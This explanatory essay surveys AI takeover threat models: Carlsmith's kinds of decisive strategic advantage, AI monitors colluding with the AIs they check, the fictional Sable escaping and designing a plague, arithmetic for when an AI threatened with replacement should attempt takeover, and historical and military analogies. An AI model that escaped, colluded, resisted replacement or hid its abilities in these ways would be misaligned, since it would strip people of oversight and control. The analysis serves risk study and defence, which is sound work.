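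Bigger training runs would not close the gap quickly. If developers enlarge the model and its training data in the same proportion, each copy also needs more computation to run, so the number of copies grows only with the square root of the training computation. A hundred times as much computation would give ten times as many copies. However, developers also train models by having them practise tasks repeatedly, which can improve a model without increasing the computation needed to run it. Training usually takes less than a year, so the same machines could run more copies at once than these totals indicate. If training took 100 days, they could run about 3.7 times as many, or roughly 700,000 instead of 190,000.

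Karnofsky's number looks too high for models built the way they are now, though it depends on assumptions that could change. A workforce of 190,000 tireless experts would be about the size of a very large technology company's. It could seriously threaten the company that owned it without being able to overpower the rest of the world.

Even 317 million AIs would at first face many more people, who could switch off their servers. Karnofsky thinks this would make a takeover harder but would probably not prevent it. The AIs could recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of better treatment, and have them buy property and servers. They could also exploit security holes at the company running them to use its machines for themselves while appearing to work for it. From a safe headquarters of this kind, they could build military equipment, develop weapons or hack into other people's computers.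 Karnofsky thinks it would not help much if different companies and governments each had their own AIs, because the outcome depends on the total strength of the AIs against that of the humans.

The reply depends on his assumption that the AIs all cooperate, but even identical AIs might not. Carlsmith compares copies that each want power for themselves to clones of a psychopathic egoist, who would have the same character but different interests.

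*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* raises the separate difficulty that AIs may not be able to amass wealth so fast. To sell anything other than software, a company has to refine physical designs, find components, run trials and get approval from regulators, while its competitors lobby against it. The first human-level AI might lose its monopoly before it had finished. These obstacles would slow an AI that sold goods more than one that made its money from trading or theft.

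Karnofsky warns that running only a few human-level AIs might not make people safer, because it would leave plenty of computing power unused. He borrows Carl Shulman's comparison of such a world to dry tinder waiting for a spark. A single escaped AI could make some copies of itself, find a few human allies and rent more and more servers, with little competition for them.

### Power that people hand over

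An AI would need less capability to take over if people put it in charge. Sotala lists reasons why its owners might let it act freely, including competition with other firms, a belief that it deserves freedom, confidence that it is safe, and desperation, for example if they are dying and hope it can save them. An AI could also be in control while officially only giving advice. If its advice to a corporation had never been wrong, an employee who ignored it would risk their job.

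In one of his scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AIs. They know this is risky, but the AIs are profitable and good at providing what people want, and in time the AIs make all the decisions. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) had already listed this gradual shift as one of four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. Sotala added that the ways can combine, since an AI that had gradually become powerful might then discover how to make itself much more powerful.

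In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar scenario in which AI progress stays slow, people patch each problem as it comes up, and everything is mostly fine. Then, on an ordinary day, the world reaches the point where coordinated AIs could remove humanity from power if they tried.

In this situation, the AIs might be able to take over just by refusing to do as they are told. They would not have to kill anyone, and the power stations and factories would still be working. Their success would depend on how well people could manage without them. A government that can fly its own aircraft and run its own electricity grid could stop using a disobedient AI, but one whose last human pilots retired ten years ago would find it much harder. People can do more to prevent this kind of takeover than the others, because they decide how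 much control to hand over and whether to keep a way of taking it back.

However, they may not feel free to decide. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 essay called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which anyone who gives their AIs more control gains a large advantage over those who don't. The commenter thought this made a sudden takeover by one AI less likely, since many militaries and corporations would already be using AIs to watch for it.

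### Alone, together or in parallel

The last two kinds of system in the table would usually involve many AIs. In 2024 Carlsmith distinguished four kinds of DSA according to how many AIs have to act and whether they have to cooperate:

- **Unilateral DSA.** One AI could take over without the cooperation of other AIs. For example, it might escape, copy itself onto computers around the world and build weapons that nobody could resist.
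- **Coordination DSA.** A set of AIs could take over if they worked together, and they are able to do so. For example, the AI that controls a country's drones and the AIs that monitor it might agree to stop obeying orders.
- **Short-term correlation DSA.** Humanity would lose power if a set of AIs all sought it within a short period, even without working together. For example, AIs in several countries might each seize the systems they run during a war, because nobody is in a position to stop them.
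- **Long-term correlation DSA.** Humanity would lose power even if the AIs' separate attempts were spread over a long period. For example, an AI might escape from a company in one country, and six months later another might escape elsewhere without knowing about the first, until there were too many to contain.

Carlsmith admits that "strategic" is a loose word for the last two advantages, because AIs that act separately have no common strategy and might even be fighting one another.

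AIs could take over without cooperating if a shared event, such as a war, made them all likely to seek power at the same time. Suppose that a takeover requires ten AIs to seek power in the same month, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so in any given month. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 10²⁰. But suppose a major war breaks out in one month out of a hundred, and each AI then has a 90% chance of seeking power, independently of the others. The chance that all ten seek power in a given month is then at least 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35%.

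A natural disaster or a rebellion by a single AI could have the same effect as a war. Carlsmith suggests that other AIs might join the first rebel to get a share of the spoils, or because they expect people to tighten controls if it fails. They wouldn't have to communicate beforehand, so preventing AIs from talking to one another defends against a coordination DSA but not against a short-term correlation DSA.

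When AIs attempt takeover separately, the time between attempts helps people if they use it to respond. The average number of uncontained rogue AIs equals the average time it takes to contain one divided by the average interval between escapes. If an AI escapes every six months and people take two months to contain it, there will usually be one or none uncontained at any time. If an AI escapes every three days and containment still takes two months, there will be about 20 at once, even if each is no more capable than before.

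### Using AIs to guard AIs

Carlsmith argues that using other AIs to stop one powerful AI from taking over may replace a unilateral DSA with a coordination DSA. He expects that developers will eventually build an AI so capable that only other powerful AI agents can keep it in check. It might take a brilliant AI to defend a network against a brilliant AI hacker, or to judge whether work that no human understands is safe. A country may also need an AI-run military to defend itself against another AI-run military. The original AI and the AIs checking it might then together control enough to take over, although none of them could do it alone.

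Carlsmith thinks it likely that people will come to depend on AI guards in this way if development continues unabated. However, the AIs would have a coordination DSA only if they were also *able* to coordinate. If they needed private channels to plan, people could monitor or close those channels. He thinks this defence may be important against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but difficult to maintain against much more capable systems.

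AIs may also cooperate in subtler ways. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that is supposed to report another's suspicious behaviour but approves it instead. The two could agree on this explicitly, or each could anticipate what the other would do. AI agents have already coordinated without authorisation, in 2026.

People can also rely less on AI agents by using ordinary tools whose workings they can verify, or AIs without long-term goals. Humans could do part of the job themselves, perhaps with help from software emulations of human brains. None of these has an obvious reason to join an AI rebellion.

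When the guards have to be AI agents, it helps if they differ from the AI they guard. Suppose that a takeover needs four AIs and that each has a 30% chance of being willing to take part. If they are copies of one model, they will probably all be willing or all unwilling, so the chance that all four are willing is close to 30%. If their willingness were independent, the chance would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Real AIs would fall somewhere in between. Carlsmith expects an AI from a company with notably different training methods to be more likely to stay loyal, but notes that AIs trained in similar ways at different companies may go wrong in similar ways. Guards can therefore reduce the risk considerably even if they create a coordination DSA, because more AIs have to be willing for a takeover to happen.

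Carlsmith calls the wider class that includes all these cases the *global vulnerability condition*. Humanity is in this condition if it keeps its power only because the AIs choose not to seek it, because people actively and successfully restrict the AIs' options, or because of some combination of the two. If an AI could take over whenever its monitoring failed, humanity is already vulnerable, however good the monitoring is. The takeover attempt needs only a chance of success too large to ignore, not near certainty.

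The condition is global only if failure could lead to a full loss of control. An AI that could secretly protect its values from retraining, but couldn't escape or take over, would create only a local vulnerability. Carlsmith thinks AI development is on course for global vulnerability by default. This claim is much weaker than the easy-takeover premise and much easier to believe, but it also supports a weaker conclusion, because people might survive several failed attempts and learn from them.

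### How capable is Sable?

Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story begins with an AI that is not yet a superintelligence. According to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains Sable, which has three advantages over earlier models: it has a humanlike long-term memory, works better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes a passage about Sable's first night on 200,000 specialised chips. In 16 hours it has over a trillion thoughts. If each were worth one English word, a human would need about 14,000 years to think them. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attracting attention.

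Sable escapes, steals money and computing power, and spreads through a smaller model that Galvanic releases to the public. It cannot safely make itself much more intelligent, because more training might change its goals and it doesn't understand its own mind well enough to redesign it by hand. Instead, it sabotages rival AI projects and builds a specialised biology AI, which designs a plague. The survivors come to depend on Sable for treatment and on robots for labour. According to SuperSummary, Sable discovers how to redesign itself, and so become a superintelligence, three years after leaving the laboratory.

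By then humanity has practically lost. The story is therefore partly about takeover by a system that is short of superintelligence but has many advantages. Sable combines the traits of three systems in the table, since it is unusually strong in decisive fields, runs many instances of itself, and gains power as people come to rely on it.

*Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, a comment on the book, argues that these advantages appear too suddenly. Sable starts out much more capable than its makers realise. An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis with a few million dollars' worth of computing would be useful for all kinds of work, so slightly weaker models should already have changed the world, and perhaps helped make it safer. The commenter also expects that Galvanic would develop a poor version of its new method before an excellent one, and that other companies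 would have AIs about as good as Sable. More gradual progress would not necessarily be safe, but the commenter thinks it would substantially reduce the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their *If Anyone Builds It* website that their story has only one AI as smart as Sable partly for realism. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they describe the story as deliberately slow. They say they could have gone straight to superintelligence by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

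*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* offers another answer, which is that an AI's underlying intelligence may rise smoothly while a particular ability, such as outwitting humanity, appears abruptly. A chess player who improves steadily may lose every game to a certain opponent for a year and then start to win. This explains how a dangerous ability could appear with little warning, but not why nobody else would have an AI nearly as good.

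Sable has fewer advantages in the video version than in the book. It reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like a scaled-up version of present language models. AI in Context made the change partly to show that a takeover might not require any great breakthrough in design. The change also affects which claim the story supports. The book compares its Sable to 200,000 brains that share their memories, which is close to a single mind. If each copy counts as a separate AI, as Carlsmith later preferred, the video's Sable needs a coordination DSA, and its copies have to be able and willing to work together.

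### Acting early or waiting

A superintelligence that was sure to win could choose when to act, but a weaker AI may have to decide whether to attempt a takeover while its chances are poor. The less it values the best outcome it could get without attempting one, the smaller the chance of success it needs for the attempt to be worthwhile.

An AI with no scruples about the method needs a 99% chance of success to justify attempting takeover if not attempting it (*B*) is worth 100, failure (*F*) is worth 0 and takeover (*T*) is worth 101. If the AI comes to think there is a 95% chance that its developer will soon replace it with a new model, and being replaced is worth nothing to it, *B* falls to 5. It then has much less to lose, so a 5% chance of success is enough, even though it is no more ambitious than before.

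Competition between AIs could also lead one to attempt a takeover early. Sotala considers two AIs that could each gain a DSA with enough preparation. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first, so an AI that expects its chances to get worse may attempt a takeover even with only a slim chance of success. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems do this, and several cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI might also have a more limited aim, such as becoming able to act independently and resist takeover by a stronger AI.

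However, an AI with poor odds will often do better to wait. Consider one that cares only about taking over, and for which failing and being replaced are equally bad. If its chance of success is *p*₁ now and will be *p*₂ later, and *s* is the chance that it will still be there to try, it should wait if

*s* × *p*₂ > *p*₁.

Suppose an AI's chance of successfully taking over is 5% now and would be 90% in a year. It should wait unless its chance of lasting the year is below about 5.6%. If its chance of success would rise only to 10%, it should act now unless it is at least 50% likely to last the year. An AI should therefore be most inclined to act early if it expects to be replaced soon or thinks people's defences will improve as fast as its own position. It has less reason to hurry if its replacement will share its goals, since the new model may be able to take over instead.

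Karnofsky expects most AIs with hostile goals to wait. He compares them to people living under a government they hate, who mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks until they see a chance to rise up together. In the meantime, the AIs would behave well and people would give them more to do. There may be warning signs, but he points out that people can go from peace to civil war or revolution quite quickly.

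An AI may also not want to attempt a takeover that is unlikely to succeed. Carlsmith thinks ordinary training might produce AIs that wouldn't pursue a 1% chance of taking over the world if it required a lot of lying, stealing and murder, even if the power would be useful to them. Even weak scruples may be enough to deter an AI when the odds are poor.

People can also make the benign alternative better, which Carlsmith lists as one way to make an AI less likely to go rogue. For example, they might promise to keep a copy of an AI they are replacing and run it again later. With *F* at 0 and *T* at 101, an AI with a 5% chance of success will accept any offer that makes its benign alternative worth more than about 5, as long as it trusts people to keep their word. An AI with a 60% chance would want more than 60. People can therefore offer a weak AI much less than a strong one, but an AI that accepts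 a deal while its chances are poor may want to renegotiate if they improve.

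## Historical cases of small groups gaining control

No AI has yet taken over a country, so people who disagree about how large an advantage it would need often argue from history. Some cite the rise of humans over other apes as evidence that intelligence brings control, and the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s as evidence that a modest advantage can be enough. Others cite countries that had a large lead but never ruled the world, such as Britain during the Industrial Revolution and the United States when it alone had atomic bombs.

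### Humans and other apes

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic structure. Humans now decide how much forest is left for chimpanzees and gorillas. Bostrom infers from this case that a superintelligence would be extremely powerful.

The dates complicate this inference. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for about 96% of that time everyone lived by hunting and gathering. These early humans probably helped wipe out many large animals, but they had little effect on gorillas. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and human brains have not grown since then. The population has grown from a few million to more than eight billion, and so has the stock of techniques that each generation learned from the one before. A human without tools or training would lose a fight with a gorilla and would probably starve in the gorilla's habitat.

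Individual intelligence still mattered. Chimpanzees have had at least as much time as humans to accumulate knowledge and have built up nothing comparable, which fits Bostrom's view that better brains made human accumulation possible. But the human example supports a narrower claim, that a species able to accumulate knowledge will eventually dominate species that can't. An AI's human opponents could accumulate knowledge too, and most of what the AI knew at first would come from human writing.

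An AI might need much less time than the 300,000 years humans took, since it would start with much of human culture and could copy itself instead of raising children. A bigger difficulty for the easy-takeover premise is that the example concerns a whole species. No single human ever had power over all the other apes, and humans never agreed on a plan to get it. They spread and cleared land for their own separate reasons, which is more like many AIs gradually displacing people than like one AI with a unilateral DSA. The apes also did not design humans and could not switch them off.

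### Three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) responds to the common objection that a new AI would start with so few resources that it would need godlike powers to beat everyone else. He describes three commanders who had only somewhat better technology and cunning than their opponents, yet defeated far larger populations within about 30 years.

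| Commander | His own men | Local allies | Disease | Political division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, from 1519 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Smallpox during the war | Neighbours and subject cities resented Aztec rule | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | Inca generals and princes | Smallpox before he arrived | Two brothers had fought over the throne | Spanish control complete by 1572 |
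| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Crucial to his success | No epidemic | Conflicts between local powers | Held strategic ports |

Cortés came close to failing. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, but then had to leave the capital, Tenochtitlan, to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. According to the American Historical Association, he lost two-thirds of his men when war forced him out of the city on 30 June 1520, and he barely survived further attacks on the way to safety in the city-state of Tlaxcala. He retook Tenochtitlan the following year, but only after a siege of nearly three months.

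The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the Spanish invasion of the Aztec Empire would have been impossible without native allies. Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Its people fought the Spaniards at first, then joined them and provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, local knowledge and a refuge. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, the historian Matthew Restall puts the Spanish share of the besieging army at less than 1%. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role.

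The allies could also leave. In late June 1521, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, about a tenth of the company. Restall writes that tens of thousands of allied fighters then went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating.

This fits the model of conquest that Kokotajlo proposes in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A claimant tries to become the ruler whom everyone expects everyone else to accept. Each victory makes this more likely and brings new allies for the next battle, so the claimant never has to beat all his opponents at once. The process can also reverse, as it briefly did in June 1521, because a defeat makes allies doubt that they have chosen the winning side.

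Pizarro depended even more on what other people believed about him. In 1532 he seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa in Cajamarca. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, calls this the betrayal of a diplomatic meeting, though popular histories present it as a decisive battle. Pizarro had offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies, and Atahualpa had offered the Spaniards maize beer, which in Inca custom marked them as his subjects. The next day Atahualpa entered the city with an unarmed bodyguard. The Spaniards had waited all day, so afraid that some of them wet themselves, with horsemen hidden in the buildings around the plaza.

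Pizarro and his men used their prisoner, the Inca ruler Atahualpa, to collect a ransom of gold and silver, then executed him and put another Inca prince on the throne. Covey argues that the Spaniards knew they had not conquered an empire. Pizarro gained access because he seemed useful and not very dangerous, and an AI might gain it the same way. The Incas were harder to beat once they knew what the Spaniards were like. Kokotajlo recounts that a later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although he failed to retake the capital.

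### Whose advantage was it?

Neither Cortés nor Pizarro could have conquered an empire with his own men alone, so their cases support an advantage that depends on recruiting others. Such an advantage could still be a unilateral DSA, because Carlsmith's definition excludes only help from other AIs. If we compare Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies to human supporters, he is a precedent for one AI that takes over by turning people against one another. Kokotajlo imagines a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers. The case is closer to a coordination DSA if we compare the Tlaxcalans to other AIs instead.

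The newcomers' power lasted only while others expected to gain by joining them. People could try to deny an AI that kind of power by settling their own quarrels, or by making clear that anyone who sides with an AI will lose by it. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés but misjudged what would follow. Carballo explains that rulers in the region usually took tribute from conquered cities and left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was building an empire that it governed directly. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century, but Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards eventually broke the treaties with their allies. A government that used an AI against its rivals might also misjudge what would follow.

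Lasting control also took much longer than the famous victories. Restall writes that when the last Aztec emperor surrendered, the thousand Spaniards present were very far from controlling Mexico, and two native city-states were in a position to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. In Peru, 40 years passed between the ambush and complete Spanish dominance. During that time, more settlers and soldiers arrived from Spain. An AI with enough hardware might add to its numbers much faster by copying itself.

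### How modest was the edge?

Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords, that their guns took two minutes to reload, and that many of them exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. In a review of Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*, Mumford (2022) writes that Covey sees Spanish and Andean societies as having broadly similar technologies. But that comparison is of whole societies, and the gap was wider in war. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas. Archaeology's *Chronology of the Conquest* (1999) lists superior weapons and the horse first among the reasons for Pizarro's success.

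Another advantage was that only the Spaniards could cross the ocean. If the Aztecs had killed every Spaniard in Mexico, Spain would have been unharmed and another expedition could have followed. An AI that runs in its opponents' data centres has no such refuge unless it escapes first.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the conquests. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, probably couldn't have taken over Mexico. He concludes that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they owed to experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro had discussed the conquest of Mexico with Cortés, according to EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru*. An AI would have no experience of taking over, but he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. It would at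 least have read about many conquests, which Pizarro could not do because he was illiterate.

Barnett and others told Kokotajlo that he had underrated disease. He first limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests. The order of events in Mexico partly supports him, since Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and taken the emperor hostage before smallpox reached the Aztec capital. In Peru the disease came first. It probably killed the ruler Huayna Capac in 1525, according to EBSCO, and his sons then fought over the succession.

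If disease killed half the people in an empire of five million, the survivors would still outnumber Cortés's original 500 men by 5,000 to one, instead of 10,000 to one. But an epidemic also kills rulers and commanders and leaves fields untended, so it can weaken a state by much more than half. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* lists smallpox among the causes of the collapse of Aztec resistance. Archaeology stresses its importance for holding the Inca lands over the long term. This long-term effect is more relevant to AI takeover, since a takeover requires permanent control, and the epidemics killed Spain's native allies as well as its enemies.

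Albuquerque's case is useful to Kokotajlo because no epidemic helped the Portuguese. Several of Albuquerque's opponents had more cannons than he did, though Portuguese ships, armour and guns were better in some respects. Within about seven years, he carried out most of his plan to control Indian Ocean trade. But he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he aimed only to seize and hold ports. The large inland states kept governing themselves. An AI that gained a similar hold on a few communications networks would have great bargaining power but would still be far short of a takeover.

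### Large leads without world domination

By about 1860, Britain had some 2% of the world's people and produced roughly half of the world's coal and iron. It had tried to keep its technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. Kokotajlo notes that spies and entrepreneurs got designs and expertise out of the country anyway. One mill worker, Samuel Slater, memorized how the latest spinning machines worked, sailed to the United States in 1789, and helped to found the American cotton industry.

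Another reason, according to Kokotajlo, is that several leading powers always kept one another in check. He thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. Britain's lead was also in industries such as cotton, which made it rich but gave its army little advantage. Its soldiers fought Napoleon with much the same muskets as the French, and its army was small by continental standards. Britain could defeat other countries' fleets, but could not have occupied France, Russia and the United States. It showed much less restraint towards countries it could conquer, and its empire eventually covered about a quarter of the world's land.

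The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. It is harder in this case to tell whether the United States was unable to conquer the world or chose not to, because it had limited means and little desire to do so. It had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not alone force a surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

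The American government also rejected calls for a preventive war. The United States was already safe and the richest country in the world, so it could do very well without attacking and would have needed a very high chance of success to justify it. The lack of an attack is therefore weak evidence about whether one would have worked. But the officers' estimate would have applied even to an AI in the same position that was willing to attack, since it would have had the same bombs and the same shortage of soldiers.

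The US nuclear monopoly also shows that a lead can survive theft. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. A bomb requires uranium and huge factories as well as a design, so stolen plans were probably less useful to the Soviet Union than stolen model weights would be to an AI rival.

### How often it works, and for whom

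Cortés and Pizarro show that a group can gain control without starting out more powerful than everyone it hopes to rule. Their success is much weaker evidence that an AI with a similar edge would almost certainly win. Suppose Cortés had to survive four crises and had an 80% chance each time. His overall chance of success would have been only about 41%, but we would still read about him because he won, and most of the commanders who failed would be forgotten.

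When someone asked about failed conquistadors after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. The success rate depends almost entirely on what we count as an attempt. If we count these parties as failures beside two successes, it is between 14% and 25%. If we count only expeditions that reached a great empire, as he would prefer, it may be close to 100%.

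Kokotajlo denies choosing his cases to fit his conclusion. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from the same period, and only then found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of. This is a fair point in favour of a common cause, but a search for conquerors will find only those who succeeded. Even if the three cases were a complete and independent sample, a true success rate of only 37% would produce three successes in a row about 5% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés.

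All three men also conquered regions without the rest of the world intervening. A participant in the same discussion asked why there had never been a world empire if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied that larger empires have more trouble with communication and different languages, and that their members feel less united as outside enemies become weaker and more distant. Another participant observed that large premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split up within a generation.

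Some of these limits might not apply to an AI. Spanish governors waited months for instructions from Madrid, whereas copies of an AI could exchange messages in seconds and might all pursue the same goal. However, an AI would face difficulties that the conquistadors did not. Cortés's men could live on Mexican maize, but an AI would need electricity and spare parts from an industry that its opponents ran. Atahualpa had no warning of Pizarro's intentions, while people have discussed AI takeover for decades and can read an AI's messages.

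## Studies of whether particular routes would work

Several researchers have studied what would obstruct a particular route to catastrophe or conquest. Few focus on AI takeover itself. Some ask whether AI could cause human extinction, and specialists in war tend to ask whether one country could use AI to dominate another. Their findings still bear on the premise that takeover would be easy, because an AI attempting it would face many of the same obstacles.

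### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how he worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They chose to study nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly see these as threats to the survival of the species. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction in these ways, leaving aside whether it would try.

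Nuclear weapons were the least promising of the three routes. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team found no plausible way for an AI to overcome these limits.

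A pandemic looked more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, though, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them after the people who ran its power stations had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying that they could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

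RAND's team judged that people could survive ordinary global warming, moving towards the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The amount needed is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, but it would still be hard to make that much in secret. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

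They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

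### Why extinction is a different test

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that an AI that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. It also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to three routes that RAND's researchers had thought of.

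Its main point is right, since people can survive a takeover, but the Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was. The German army had been fighting its way across the country for four days before the bombing and was ready to occupy it. A small number of deaths was enough to force a surrender only because a large army backed the threat. The Dutch government continued the war from London, and the occupation ended after five years.

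RAND's four requirements also look different when the aim is takeover:

| Requirement | For extinction | For takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | To kill everyone | To gain power, or something that power would help with |
| Physical control | Of whatever does the killing | Of key systems, or of the people who run them |
| Persuasion and concealment | Until it is too late to stop the killing | Until people can no longer take power back |
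| Survival without people | Essential | Only if the AI wants to do without them |

Takeover is easier than extinction in that the AI can keep a human workforce, though it then has to stay in control of those people. RAND's scepticism about extinction is therefore little evidence of whether an AI could rule over living people.

The study does not support the premise either, because failing to rule out a scenario does not show that it would almost certainly succeed. Vermeer's team tested whether extinction was possible and chose not to estimate its probability, because they doubted that such forecasts were useful to policymakers. They noted that a capable enemy might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. This makes extinction more likely than the separate results suggest, but a plan that needed several methods to work together could also fail in more ways.

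### Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons may matter more as a defence against takeover than as a way of killing everyone. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. As long as several countries have it, no government can conquer them without risking its own destruction.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered whether AI could remove a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack in a Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. They think an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry its leaders' orders, or defend itself so well that retaliation no longer mattered. AI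 may help with each of these, in their view, but making success nearly certain will be extremely hard even with AI.

Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the quietest submarines are so hard to detect that they have sometimes collided with one another. Getting much better at finding them would not be enough for an attacker, because each may carry as many as 200 warheads, and missing even one would probably rule out any meaningful victory.

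An attacker that has to destroy every target must be very reliable against each one. If there are 100 targets and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance overall, it would need about a 99.99% chance with each target.

Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, either. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not be confident enough to act on it. An AI deciding for itself would not have to convince a president, but it could still be mistaken. Suppose it calculates a 99% chance of success, but there is a one in ten chance that the calculation rests on an error that would ruin the attack, such as mistaking decoys for real launchers. The true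 chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. More careful thought could catch some errors, but others would be discovered only during the attack.

Defenders can add to the attacker's doubts quite cheaply. They can build decoys, put netting over roads or move their launchers faster, and Winter-Levy points out that many such measures don't require technology as advanced as the attacker's. This counts against the idea that a lead in AI brings domination, because the weaker side only has to make the stronger side unsure that an attack would succeed.

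Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very fast takeoff. They say the outcome depends on whether AI progress moves faster than other countries can adapt. If a country used AI to get more out of intelligence it had already collected, its rivals might not find out in time. A vast new missile defence would be much easier to see. Temporary weakness has a precedent in the Cold War, when the US Navy was for a time quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. But even in a fast takeoff, the laws of physics would apply, and armed forces would need time to test new systems and learn to use them.

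In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang claim that superintelligence might yield a weapon that overturns deterrence. Govind Pimpale explains in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that they accept a DSA is possible in theory but expect that a rival who believed this would attack or sabotage the leading project first. If so, the prospect of such a weapon could start a conflict long before anyone knew whether it would work.

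In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks that deterrence has held more because countering nuclear weapons is expensive than because of physical limits. Until now, a country could add nuclear weapons more cheaply than an attacker could counter them. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten for the country with the best AI. That country might then be able to afford a disarming strike, while its rivals struggled to pay for countermeasures.

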